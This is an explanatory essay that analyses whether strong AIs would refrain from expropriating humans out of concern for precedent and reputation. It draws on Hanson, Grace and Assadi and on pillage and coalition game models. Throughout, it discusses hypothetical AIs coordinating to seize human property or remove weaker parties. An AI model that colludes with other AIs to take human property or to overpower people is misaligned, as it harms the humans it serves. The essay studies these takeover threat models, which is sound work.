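# Reputation and precedent as reasons for AIs to respect human property

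## What would an AI gain by taking human property, and what might stop it?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI systems far stronger than humans would still leave human property alone out of self-interest. These writers are concerned with expropriation, which means taking property from its owner without consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. They give two kinds of reason against it, neither of which requires an AI to care about people. A precedent reason is that taking from others makes it likelier that someone will later take from the taker. A reputation reason is that those who see the taking will stop dealing with the taker, or will deal on worse terms.

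The economist Robin Hanson argued that AIs would have reason to respect human property in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and in a sequel, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which reuses part of an essay he wrote in 1994. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, at first found his view unlikely but later moved somewhat towards it. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, took up the argument again in *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as does Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, in *Dos Capital*. All of them are willing to suppose that human labour will one day be worth little or nothing to AIs, but they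 disagree about what would then happen to human property.

### Owners who no longer work

A small model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows how labour might lose its value. Total output is Y = F(K, S), where K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and S is the thinking that directs it, done by humans, AI or both. K and S complement each other, since production takes both machines and instructions for them. As long as some essential tasks need a person, human thought is scarce and wages keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero and capital's share rises towards one. Even the share going to AI software shrinks in the long run, because software can spread to all available hardware, and hardware then becomes the scarce input.

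Trammell and Patel (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that capital has needed human labor to be useful. A third hammer adds little when its owner has only two hands, and this limit has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 percent. Robots that can work without people would remove the limit.

Humans would then be rentiers, people who live on income from property and sell no labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan describes a world around the year 2100 in which AIs do practically all the work and people live off land and companies. Assadi accepts this picture and adds that people could own chip and data firms and the companies that make AIs, though not the AIs themselves, since he would free them. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay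 on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows a comparison of humans to the landed aristocracies that lived on rents before the Industrial Revolution. Hanson compares them to a person choosing a foreign country to retire to, who has few skills to offer there and mostly wants the locals to respect property.

Not everybody could live comfortably off their property. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. The poorer half keep about half of their assets in real estate, mostly their homes, which don't help make chips or robots. Many people would therefore depend on public transfers, which are an indirect claim on property. Patel writes in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that shares and a tax-funded basic income are both worth something only if AIs keep operating inside the existing legal system. Mowshowitz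 thinks one of Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions is that private property will continue to be respected.

Humans could also lose their place in the economy without being expropriated. In one scenario that Growiec and colleagues describe, AIs respect human ownership but accumulate their own capital so quickly that the human economy becomes a tiny fraction of the whole. In their next scenario, the two economies come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and AIs seize all physical capital and set human incomes at whatever level they like, possibly zero. Precedent and reputation could give AIs a reason not to seize property in the second scenario, but they would not keep the AI economy from outgrowing the human one in the first.

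### When taking pays

Grace starts from a simple calculation. Let V be the value of a piece of property to a stronger party, C the cost of seizing it, and P the value of what the present owner would produce with it. The stronger party takes the property when

V − C > P.

Suppose a woman owns a field where an AI could build solar panels and robot workshops worth 100. Evicting her would cost 10. If left alone, she would grow vegetables worth 30. Taking the field yields 100 − 10 = 90, so the AI does better by 60 than if it leaves her alone. Anything that protects her must reduce the AI's gain from taking the field by at least 60.

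The comparison overstates the owner's value to a selfish AI, which benefits only from the vegetables it gets through trade or tax. If she eats them all, P is zero from its point of view. Progress in AI also tends to move every term against her, because better technology makes the field more valuable to the AI, eviction easier, and her vegetables easier to replace.

The AI's gain depends heavily on the kind of property. If hardware limits growth, people who own data centres and robot factories own what a growing AI economy needs most. A suburban house would be worth little to an AI apart from its land, and Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Shares are claims enforced through courts and company registers. AIs that ran the registers could expropriate shareholders by ceasing to honour those claims, so C might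 be close to zero for shares.

If the AI economy grows many times larger than the human one, AIs will have little to gain from taking human property, relative to what they already have. Hanson notes that ganging up on a minority takes a lot of effort and resources, so the minority has to be rich enough to make it worthwhile. As the human share of wealth shrinks, it might become too small to justify the effort. This argument offers little reassurance about land and energy, since AIs cannot make more of the Earth's surface, and AIs may find it much easier to coordinate than people have.

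The calculation involves one strong party and one weak party. Grace herself doubted that its result carries over to a world with many of each, where other people and other AIs are watching.

### Six possible restraints

At least six things could stop an AI from taking human property: human resistance, human labour worth buying, the AI's kindness or trained values, law, precedent and reputation. Writers often conflate them, but they fail under different conditions.

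Resistance raises C. In the example, the woman and her neighbours would have to raise the cost of eviction from 10 to 70 to deter it. In the AXRP interview, Assadi observes that insurgents have often made victory costly for much stronger enemies, and Filan adds that as AIs grow richer, they own more that an angry human could blow up. Filan also acknowledges that AIs may be far better at security. Assadi does not rely on resistance, which would be an odd argument in a debate about parties too weak to stop a taker by force.

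P. Salib and Goldstein (2026), who want the law to let AIs make contracts and hold property, rely on AIs continuing to gain from trade with human workers. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) models a paperclip-making AI that wants zinc, which humans produce. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI is short-sighted. This is somewhat reassuring, but when punishment fails in his models, the AI holds back because it wants the zinc that people will produce later. That incentive does not protect someone who lives off the rent from a field, because the field would still be there without her.

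An AI may also leave property alone out of something like kindness, or because its developers trained it to respect owners. If developers could be sure of producing such AIs, it would be much less urgent to know whether precedent and reputation would also restrain them. The debate mostly concerns AIs that lack these motives, so Thompson assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Compassion and law would keep people from robbing the very old even if precedent did not matter, so the fact that people don't rob them is weak evidence about precedent.

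Law protects property by threatening to punish theft. In Thompson's first model, humans punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself, and the AI obeys only when it expects punishment. So law needs an enforcer who is stronger than the thief and willing to act. Human governments may not remain stronger than AIs. If AIs come to serve as the soldiers, police and judges, human owners will rely on AIs to restrain other AIs, which raises the question of why they would do it. A stronger party can also keep the courts but change the law to let it take the property.

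Humans' ability to resist and the value of their labour may both dwindle to nothing, and whether AIs are kind depends on how their training turned out. Precedent and reputation depend on how AIs stand towards one another, so in principle they could protect people who were weak and idle, even if AIs did not care about them. They could also give AI judges and police a motive to enforce the law. But they require other agents whose behaviour matters to the taker. In the example, the missing 60 has to come from what those agents do after seeing the eviction.

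Reputation and precedent are easy to confuse. A merchant who has sold his business and lives on savings no longer needs trading partners, so a bad reputation would do him little harm, but he could lose a lot if theft became normal. A freelancer with no savings depends on his reputation but has little to lose to theft. An AI could likewise be strongly influenced by one of these concerns and hardly at all by the other.

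### What holds property up

Both reasons assume that property is a convention, a practice each person follows because he expects others to follow it. In the standard example, people drive on the right, whichever side they prefer, because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. Similarly, a buyer pays for a house because she expects neighbours, banks and police to treat it as hers, and they do so partly because everyone else does. The convention is also useful. Assadi remarks that without it he would have to go from door to door each night looking for an empty bed, and that a restaurant owner who expected to lose the place tomorrow might not clean the floors.

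Assadi's larger example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi grants that they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but he thinks the larger reason is that such a seizure would damage everyone's trust in property.

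A convention needs some way of settling on one arrangement among many. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an outcome people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who lose each other in a department store, with no phones, will probably both try the main entrance. When people ask who owns a field, the name already in the land register serves the same purpose, and Assadi calls the security of property a focal point in this sense. But there may be more than one possible focal point, such as "whoever is in the register" and "whoever is in the register and is an AI."

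An AI that takes a field gains it at once, but the losses from broken trust come slowly, so whether the AI benefits overall depends on how patient it is. An agent's discount rate measures how much less it values a gain for each year it must wait. Someone who values 105 dollars in a year the same as 100 dollars today has a discount rate of 5 percent. Suppose that taking the field gains the AI a net 60 now but loses it 10 a year forever, starting next year. The present value of a permanent yearly loss is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. At 5 percent, the loss is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200, which is more than 60, so the AI does better by leaving the field alone. At 20 percent, the loss is worth 50, so the AI does better by taking it.

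Thompson expects superintelligent systems to be patient because a program with backups has no natural lifespan, and he warns that deliberately building short-sighted AIs could make them more predatory. But even with backups, an AI has reason to hurry if it expects its developer to replace it within the year or a rival to take the property first.

The last concept is dominance. A system or coalition is dominant if it is stronger than everyone else combined. A coalition here is any group of agents that acts together, whether or not law binds it. For example, a shareholder with 40 percent of a company's votes may be the largest but can still be outvoted if the others join against her, whereas one with 51 percent cannot. Likewise, if three AIs held 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world's military power, none would be dominant, but any two acting together would be.

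Counting the parties is not straightforward, because an AI can run as many copies at once. Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. By that definition, a million copies of one model working towards the same end are one party with their combined strength.

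## Why might an AI fear setting a precedent?

The argument from precedent is much older than AI. In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, which they thought mattered only between equals, so the Melians appealed to Athens' own interest. They argued that anyone in danger should be able to invoke what is fair and right, and that Athens needed this protection as much as anyone, because if its empire fell, others would take a terrible revenge and make an example of it.

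The Athenians replied that they were content to take that risk. They feared Sparta less than a revolt by their own subjects, who they thought would see mercy towards Melos as weakness. They also denied that restraint would gain them anything. They argued that whoever has power rules, and that the Melians would do the same in their place. When Melos surrendered that winter, the Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and settled the island themselves.

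Eleven years later, Athens lost its fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody slept the night the news arrived, because people expected the treatment they had given the Melians and several other small Greek peoples. Corinth and Thebes urged Sparta to destroy the city. Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the Persian wars, and instead made Athens give up its walls, most of its remaining ships and control of its foreign policy. So the envoys had judged Sparta correctly, although it was a close call. The Melians' argument depends on whether Corinth and Thebes would have been milder if Athens had spared Melos, which Xenophon does not tell us.

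### A law that AIs need for themselves

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gave a modern version of the Melian argument. It concerned uploads, which are software copies of human brains, and Hanson expected them to multiply quickly and take over a great deal of work. He compared what would stop them from refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone else's capital to what stops short people from killing all the tall people tonight. Short people know that blond people might be killed next week, and some of their best friends are tall. In a footnote, he applied similar reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

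Hanson wrote his 2009 post after a workshop where most of the two dozen experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values. He thought they were overlooking a larger issue. People who have to emigrate look for a country where they can find work, buy good things cheaply and live without much fear of theft or violence. They don't choose it by how its people answer surveys about their values. Hanson compared humans to retirees, who don't need to find work. He argued that if robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

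The argument relies heavily on the same law protecting both AIs and humans. AIs with different goals would have disputes over land, energy and contracts, and would need some way to settle them. If the rules that protect one AI from another also protect humans, an AI can't remove humans' protection without weakening its own. But if AIs found another way to settle disputes among themselves, they could let human law decay without risking their own property.

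Hanson's commenters worried about extermination, so he addressed that scenario the next day on Overcoming Bias. Everyone outside some small group could in principle agree to rob or kill its members, and retirees are an obvious target because they no longer produce anything. Hanson argued that the first agreement would make the next one easier to organise, so everyone who joined the first would have more to fear afterwards. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear about the plan early, and its members could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest robbing somebody else instead.

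In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned of disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values. He argued that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who share few values, and that these arrangements depend more on commitments and monitoring than on empathy. He conceded that wars and theft still happen. He advised having humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that the line between them would matter less.

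### Punishment and the fear of being next

Hanson's examples all involve people sparing other people, so they might depend on something specific to humans. Grace tried to work out how much of the system would survive without human nature. She imagined a group in which nobody is stronger than everyone else combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the fighting leaves the group as a whole worse off. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. It holds as long as most of the group, weighted by power, keeps the commitment.

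Fear of punishment helps keep AIs committed to respecting human property. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs and a human population with no power. Six of the AIs would have to agree before they could safely take the humans' property. An organiser has to sound out the others, and any of them might report the organiser to the rest. Those who keep quiet risk punishment too, so reporting is the safe choice. Each new recruit makes a leak more likely, and the other AIs will take the plot more seriously as it grows.

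Even if the organiser could reach all the others in perfect secrecy, Grace thought that many of them would still have a reason to refuse. If six AIs rob the humans and divide the proceeds, each has seen the others join a successful robbery. Each will therefore expect the others to join again, which makes joining the next attempt more attractive. Since the humans have nothing left, the next victim will probably be an AI, possibly one of the six. An AI deciding whether to take part in the first robbery has to weigh that risk against its share.

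Fear of setting a precedent can protect property even if some of the AIs don't share it. If five of the ten were certain that they would always be among the takers, they would still need a sixth, and the other five would have reason to refuse. But if six were certain, they could go ahead without the others.

Punishment deters a minority only while the majority remains willing to punish, so it can't explain by itself why the law survives. Members of the majority also have a motive to stay loyal because they fear that their own property would be taken next. If one plot succeeded, punishment would also become weaker, since an AI approached about a second plot would be less confident that the others would back it up if it reported the plotters.

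Grace considered two restraints that AIs might lack, compassion and conformity. She suspected that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they were guaranteed that everything would go back to normal afterwards. Less compassionate creatures would find it easier to organise a robbery, though she doubted that compassion accounted for much of the law's stability. She gave little evidence for this, citing criminals and hated minorities, whom she thought the law usually leaves much better off than they would be without it, and admitted that she hadn't looked into it extensively. Conformity helps preserve whatever arrangement exists but could also speed up its collapse once enough people have changed sides.

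She also argued that the gap between AIs and humans matters less than the number of powerful agents. Three agents who together are as powerful as everyone else could organise a takeover in a few conversations, whereas millions of people would need a great many. If there were many strong AIs, organising a majority of them would be about as hard as organising a majority of humans is today, even if humans had no power. On this view, humans should worry about how many AI developers survive and whether their systems act independently.

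### AIs that will one day be obsolete

Assadi thinks that taking property would make other owners fear they were next, as he supposes other Americans would if forty-nine states seized Alaska. People would also work and invest less, so even owners who kept their property would find less to buy. His main evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned farm produce between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The comparison is limited because Russia was in a civil war and the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the grain. If humans did no work, taking their property would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs who did the work.

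Filan similarly argued that Alaskans would put up some fight and that any other American can easily imagine being in their position. He doubted that very capable AIs would see themselves in humans who produced nothing.

Assadi imagined three kinds of AI above the humans, with A the weakest, B in the middle and C the strongest. If the stronger AIs take the humans' property, the A AIs will see that they are now at the bottom. Filan objected that the A AIs would still be doing useful work, so the others could take property only from those who were useless, and the A AIs would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that the A AIs will probably not be useful forever. Once better systems can do their jobs, the A AIs will be in the humans' position, owning what they have saved and producing nothing. A rule that allows taking property from those who don't work is therefore bad for anyone who expects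 to live off savings some day.

The reply matters most for the C AIs, because they have the most power to take property. They too could be obsolete once a D generation arrives, but their restraint protects them only if it makes the D AIs more likely to respect old owners. The D AIs have a selfish reason to respect them only if they expect an E generation. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, that generation could take freely. The one before it would know this, and so would have no reason to hold back either. Assadi's argument works better if no AI can tell whether it is in the last generation.

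Filan pointed out that the argument also assumes that AIs keep improving after humans are obsolete and that new AIs differ in some meaningful way from old ones. He found this plausible but could imagine progress ending once designers had got all they could out of each atom. Assadi thought that change would be enough even without progress, because fashions shift and the AIs that are best at making one year's toy may not be the best at making the next year's. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire, though he put no weight on this, and Filan remarked that developers would prefer to build AIs that didn't want to.

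Upgrades are a harder problem for Assadi's argument. An old AI that can always be improved enough to keep its job has little to fear from a rule against the useless. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan pointed out that developers can log an AI's training data, inspect its internal workings and design it to be easy to improve, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be updated. If he is right, the fear of obsolescence depends on whether developers keep upgrading old AIs or replace them, and on whether an AI regards its upgraded version as itself.

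Assadi argued that even AIs that would never become obsolete might have a reason to respect human property. They might employ or trade with AIs that would become obsolete, and those AIs might stop working for the same wages after seeing humans' property taken.

### Why the AIs should own something first

An AI that owns nothing has no property to lose if theft becomes normal. This is why Assadi wants AIs to have property rights while humans are still in charge. He would let them earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and own shares, bonds and land. Only AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations would get these rights, and he didn't think models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 qualified. His example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It might like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but that would take a violent revolution, which might fail. It could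 instead work, invest and buy paperclips. If there are many AIs and none can win alone, Assadi expects it to prefer the steady income.

He also expects a period in which AIs and humans have to work together under human property law, because AIs are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. By the time human labour is worthless, the AIs' savings would be in the same banks and company registers as everyone else's, so it would be hard to wreck one set of claims without damaging the other. The shorter this period is, the less AIs will have saved by the end of it.

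The proposal is also supposed to make AIs safer by giving companies a commercial reason to build AIs that want to hand money back. A company that had to pay its AIs wages could recover the cost of training them only if they chose to do so. In the AXRP interview, Filan wondered what property rights would add in that case, since a company that can train an AI to give up its wages can presumably train it to leave people alone. Assadi agreed that the proposal would be pointless if companies could be sure of always being able to train AIs this way. He expects early AIs to be easy to align, but thinks that values will drift as companies build and copy later ones, and he wants property to be secure before that happens.

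Assadi argues that humans have no instinctive attachment to property, so AIs may not need one to respect it. Hunter-gatherer bands expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, shun or sometimes murder one who persistently refuses. Assadi thinks respect for property came later because it helps large societies coordinate, and that AIs would need coordination too. But the same example shows that people can live for a very long time under a convention of taking from their most productive members. AIs will need some convention, but it may not be one that protects people who live off income from property.

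### How much fear is enough?

Hanson, Grace and Assadi don't estimate how likely an AI would be to lose its property after taking from humans, but we can at least work out how likely it would have to be to deter the AI. Let W be the AI's wealth and g what it would gain by taking human property, after subtracting the cost of seizing it. The AI earns a yearly return r on its wealth, spends that return, and discounts the future at the same rate r. Suppose that taking human property creates a chance h, every year from then on, that someone takes everything the AI has.

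If the AI leaves humans alone, it receives rW a year forever. Dividing by the discount rate gives a present value of W. If it takes, it receives r(W + g) a year until it loses everything, and the yearly chance of loss works like an addition to the discount rate. The present value is

r(W + g) / (r + h).

Taking pays when this is greater than W, which simplifies to

h < r · g / W.

Suppose the AI has 100, the humans own 2 and the rate is 5 percent. The limit is 0.05 × 2 / 100, or 0.1 percent a year. If taking the humans' property creates a greater yearly risk of losing everything, the AI does better to leave them alone. If the humans own 900, the limit is 45 percent, and the AI would gain by taking their property even if it expected to lose everything within two or three years.

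| Human property (AI's wealth = 100) | Human share of the total | Taking pays if the yearly risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 20% | 1.25% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 900 | 90% | 45% |

The fear of setting a precedent is weakest while humans still own most things, and an AI with no wealth of its own has no such fear. This supports Assadi's proposal, since every addition to W lowers the limit. It also means something else has to protect humans early on. At that stage they may still be able to resist, and their labour may still be worth buying. The danger would come if both protections faded before AIs owned much property.

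The limit also depends on how many AIs split the property, because g is one AI's share. If ten AIs with 100 each split 900 of human property equally, each gains 90 and the limit falls from 45 percent to 4.5 percent. Saving lowers the limit too. An AI that reinvested everything for a century before spending any of it would be exposed to the risk for all hundred years, so with 2 to gain, its limit would be about 0.02 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent.

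The formula assumes that the AI is risk-neutral, so it values a 50 percent chance of 200 the same as a certain 100. Hanson expected evolution among copied minds to favour roughly this attitude over the long term, and an AI that valued every paperclip equally would be risk-neutral. An AI that valued its first 100 more than a second 100 would be more cautious and would hold back at lower levels of risk.

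The formula also assumes that the AI's property is perfectly safe if it leaves humans alone. If the AI already faces a yearly risk k of losing everything, the limit rises to (r + k) · g / W, because wealth that may disappear anyway is worth less to protect. With k at 5 percent, the limit in the first example doubles to 0.2 percent. The term h counts only the risk that the AI's own choice adds. An AI that expects the others to rob the humans anyway will face the precedent whether or not it joins them, so it may as well take its share. The Athenian envoys at Melos reasoned similarly. If the strong always take what they can, sparing the weak does not protect you from the strong, so h is zero and any gain makes taking worthwhile.

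## Whom do the strong spare in formal models of taking?

The Athenian envoys at Melos assumed that the strong take whatever they can. Game theorists have built models in which everyone behaves this way. The players have no law, keep no promises, feel no pity, and rob anyone they can at a profit. But they also look ahead to what will happen after the robbery, and sometimes this is enough to make them leave weaker players alone. Grace thought that one robbery would teach the robbers to expect another, but players in these models already expect the worst, so a robbery matters only because it changes who is strong enough to rob whom next.

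### When loot makes the robber stronger

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced the pillage game, in which any group can rob a weaker group, always succeeds, and loses nothing by doing so. In the simplest version, a group's power is the total wealth of its members, so loot makes robbers stronger. A group can't rob victims who are as strong as it is, and players who would neither gain nor lose stay out of the fight.

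Suppose Ann has half of all wealth and Bob and Carol have a quarter each. Ann could rob Bob if Carol stood aside. But Ann would then have three quarters and could rob Carol too. Carol foresees this and sides with Bob. Together they have as much as Ann, so the robbery fails.

The other possible robberies fail as well. Bob and Carol together are only as strong as Ann, and Bob alone is only as strong as Carol. Ann and Bob could rob Carol together, but if Ann got any of the loot, she would have more than half of all wealth and would rob Bob next. Bob would be safe only if he kept all of it, which would leave him and Ann with half each. Ann would then gain nothing by helping him.

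Carol intervenes only because she looks ahead. If she cared only about the current robbery, she would stand aside, since Ann isn't attacking her yet. Among short-sighted players, a split survives only if one player has everything or two players have half each.

Jordan used the stable set, a concept from early game theory, to describe what far-sighted players do. A set of splits is stable if no group can force a move that benefits its members from one split in the set to another. It must also be true that, from any split outside the set, some group can force a move that benefits its members to a split inside it. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) shows that, for three players, the only splits in the stable set are those where one player has everything, two have half each, or one has half and the others a quarter each, regardless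 of which player has which share.

With more players, the stable splits are those in which everyone has either nothing or a share from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Nobody can force a move between two such splits. Anyone who gains must at least double their holding or start from nothing, so the winners together gain at least as much as they already had. Their gain equals the losers' loss, which can't be more than the losers had. The winners therefore can't have been richer than the losers, and so they weren't strong enough to rob them. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) report in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* that Jordan also proved that this game has only one stable set.

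A very small owner can therefore be safe. Suppose Ann has half of the total wealth, Bob a quarter, and Carol and Dan an eighth each. If Ann took Dan's eighth, she would have more than everyone else combined and could then rob Bob and Carol. So they side with Dan, and the three together match Ann. If Bob tried to rob Dan instead, Carol would side with Dan, because Bob would rob her next.

This protection depends on exact ties. If Ann had 51 percent, Bob 25 and Carol 24, Ann would take everything. If Ann had 49 percent, Bob 26 and Carol 25, any two of them could rob the third and stop once each had half. Real fortunes grow at different rates, so they would soon move away from any stable split. The game explains well why Carol might defend Bob, but it is a poor guide to how long he would stay safe.

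*Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) analyses a game in which robbers need more than half of all wealth, not just more than their victims have. Small owners need fewer coincidences to be safe under this rule. Any split in which one player has exactly half is stable, however unevenly the others divide the rest, because anyone who helped the richest player get more would be helping to create someone who could take everything.

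### When the strong remove a rival for good

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a different model in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). It concerns ruling groups such as juntas, in which each member has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. They can't commit to stopping there, so they may go on to remove some of their own members.

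Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and call them by those numbers. None of them has more than half of the total power of 12, but any two together do.

| Coalition | Removes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Three and Four | Five | Four removes Three |
| Three and Five | Four | Five removes Three |
| Four and Five | Three | Five removes Four |

Any two of the three could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join the coalition, and all three stay in power.

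If a fourth member with a power of 0.1 joins, Three, Four and Five can remove it together and return to the position where none of them can safely attack another. Five's share of the benefits rises from 41.3 to 41.7 percent, and the other two shares rise in the same proportion. The gain is tiny, but they risk nothing to get it. The newcomer can't protect itself by joining two of the others against the third, because 0.1 is too little to restrain the stronger partner afterwards. If Three, Four and the newcomer removed Five, for example, Four would still outweigh the other two.

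Great strength doesn't guarantee safety either. A newcomer with a power of 10 would be by far the strongest member, but Three, Four and Five would together have 12 of the total power of 22. They could remove the newcomer and again be safe from one another.

A small member can survive if the others need it. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example with four members whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest has slightly less power than the other three combined, who have 21. If any one of the three disappeared, the strongest would outweigh the remaining two and remove them. The three could remove the strongest together, but then the member with 11 would outweigh the other two. So everyone stays, including the weakest, because the middle two can't outweigh the strongest without it.

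The weakest member is safer when the strongest has 20 than when it has 17. If the strongest had only 17, the middle two, with 18 between them, could hold it in check on their own, so the three strongest could remove the weakest and remain in balance.

In the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model, a party is thus safe only if it is pivotal, meaning that removing it would change who can overpower whom among the rest. The member with a power of 3 is pivotal beside a rival of 20 but not beside one of 17. The newcomer with a power of 0.1 is not pivotal beside Three, Four and Five.

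The two models differ about small owners because they make different assumptions about whether taking makes the taker stronger. In Jordan's game it does, so robbing even a small owner can upset a balance of power that others depend on, which gives them a reason to defend that owner. In the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model, the victim's power disappears with the victim. After Three, Four and Five remove the newcomer, their strength relative to one another is unchanged, so none of them has a reason to object.

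### When the fights are uncertain

In both models the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn let chance decide. If attackers with total power a fight defenders with total power d, the attackers win with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α),

where α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When α is 1, a side with twice the power wins two thirds of the time. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the original model.

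The balance between Three, Four and Five may not hold after this change. Suppose α is 2 and Four considers joining Five against Three. They would win with probability 81/90, or 90 percent. Five would then attack Four, and Four would win with probability 16/41, or 39 percent. Four's chance of ending up with everything is therefore about 35 percent, slightly better than the third of the benefits that Four gets in peace. So Four joins, knowing that Five will attack next. If α were 3, the chance would fall to just under 33 percent, and Four would refuse.

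More predictable fights thus make such coalitions less attractive, but they create another danger. Four can attack Five without Three's agreement. Three would have preferred peace, but whoever wins will attack Three next. Three joins Four's side because it would rather face Four than Five in that last fight. Polborn and Polborn show that this happens whenever the two weaker players together outweigh the strongest, all three differ in strength, and α is large enough. They conclude that three-way balances are rarely stable, since stability requires large differences in power between all three players and fights that are neither too random nor too predictable.

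These models assume that players don't mind risk and that fighting destroys nothing. A cautious player might prefer a guaranteed third of the benefits to a 35 percent chance of all of them, so caution would make peace more likely. The effect of destruction is harder to predict. It could keep two survivors from fighting each other, but that would also make it safer for them to gang up on a third player.

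Their main historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin against Trotsky. Stalin then broke with them and, with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, expelled them from the party leadership. Trotsky, who had kept out of that fight, was expelled next, and by 1930 Stalin had also expelled Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky from the politburo. All six men were killed on Stalin's orders or took their own lives over the next decade or so. In the original model this can't happen, because anyone who would be removed in the second round refuses to take part in the first.

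### How often did people spare each other?

Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii, tested a simplified version of the model in the laboratory. The 132 students played up to 15 games each in groups of three, which the software reshuffled after every game. It gave the players powers of 20, 35 and 45 at random and picked one of them to propose a coalition. A proposal passed if the players who voted for it had more than half of the total power. Players outside the coalition were then eliminated and got nothing. The survivors could propose again, so the stronger member of a pair could remove the weaker one and keep the whole pot, usually five dollars.

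If all players look ahead, the player with 20 should refuse any pair, the player with 35 should refuse to pair with 45, and all three should share the pot. The three shared it in about 30 percent of the early paid games and about 40 percent of the later ones. More than half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything.

Players who could remove their partner usually did. When the player with 20 proposed a pair with the player with 35 and the proposal passed, the player with 35 then removed the player with 20 in 79 percent of cases.

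The stronger players often tried to exploit the weakest one. In 73 percent of their offers, players with 35 proposed a pair with the player who had 20. This was their most profitable strategy, earning them $2.84 on average, while a three-way split would have earned them $1.75. It worked because about half of the players with 20 accepted. More of them learned to refuse with practice, and the share of players whose choices were best described as short-sighted fell from 29 percent in the early games to 19 percent in the later ones.

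In some sessions the last game had a pot of 50 dollars. All three players shared it in 62 percent of those games, compared with 40 percent of the last games with smaller pots. There were only 11 sessions, so a comparison between them can't rule out chance, but a regression on individual games found that the large pot made sharing more likely.

In the experiment, fear of being the next target deterred attacks only to the extent that the person invited to join understood the danger. AIs that calculate better than undergraduates would presumably behave more as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that three careful players would remove a fourth who was too weak to matter, and the experiment did not test this because it had no such player.

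### What kind of power does human property give?

Jordan's assumption that loot makes the taker stronger seems right for data centres and robot factories, which an AI could use to run more copies of itself and build more machines. It seems wrong for houses, and for company shares unless the shares gave the AI control of something useful.

But in Jordan's game wealth also makes its owner stronger, and it's doubtful that this holds for humans who don't work. Carol's quarter adds to her strength when Ann attacks, whereas a retired person who owns a data centre can't use it to fight. If AIs run and guard it, the human owner adds nothing to the defence. The property would then affect the balance of power between AIs only by strengthening whoever took it.

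Suppose Three, Four and Five are AIs with power 3, 4 and 5, and humans own data centres that would add 3 to the power of any AI that seized them. If Five took them, it would have 8 against the others' combined 7, so Three and Four have a reason to stop Five, and they can, with 7 against 5. If Four took them, it would have 7 against 8, and the others would be in no greater danger than before. If the data centres added only 1, Five would reach 6 by taking them, and the others would still have no reason to worry. The other AIs have a reason to step in only if the human property would add enough power to close the gap between the strongest AI and the rest combined, which here is 2.

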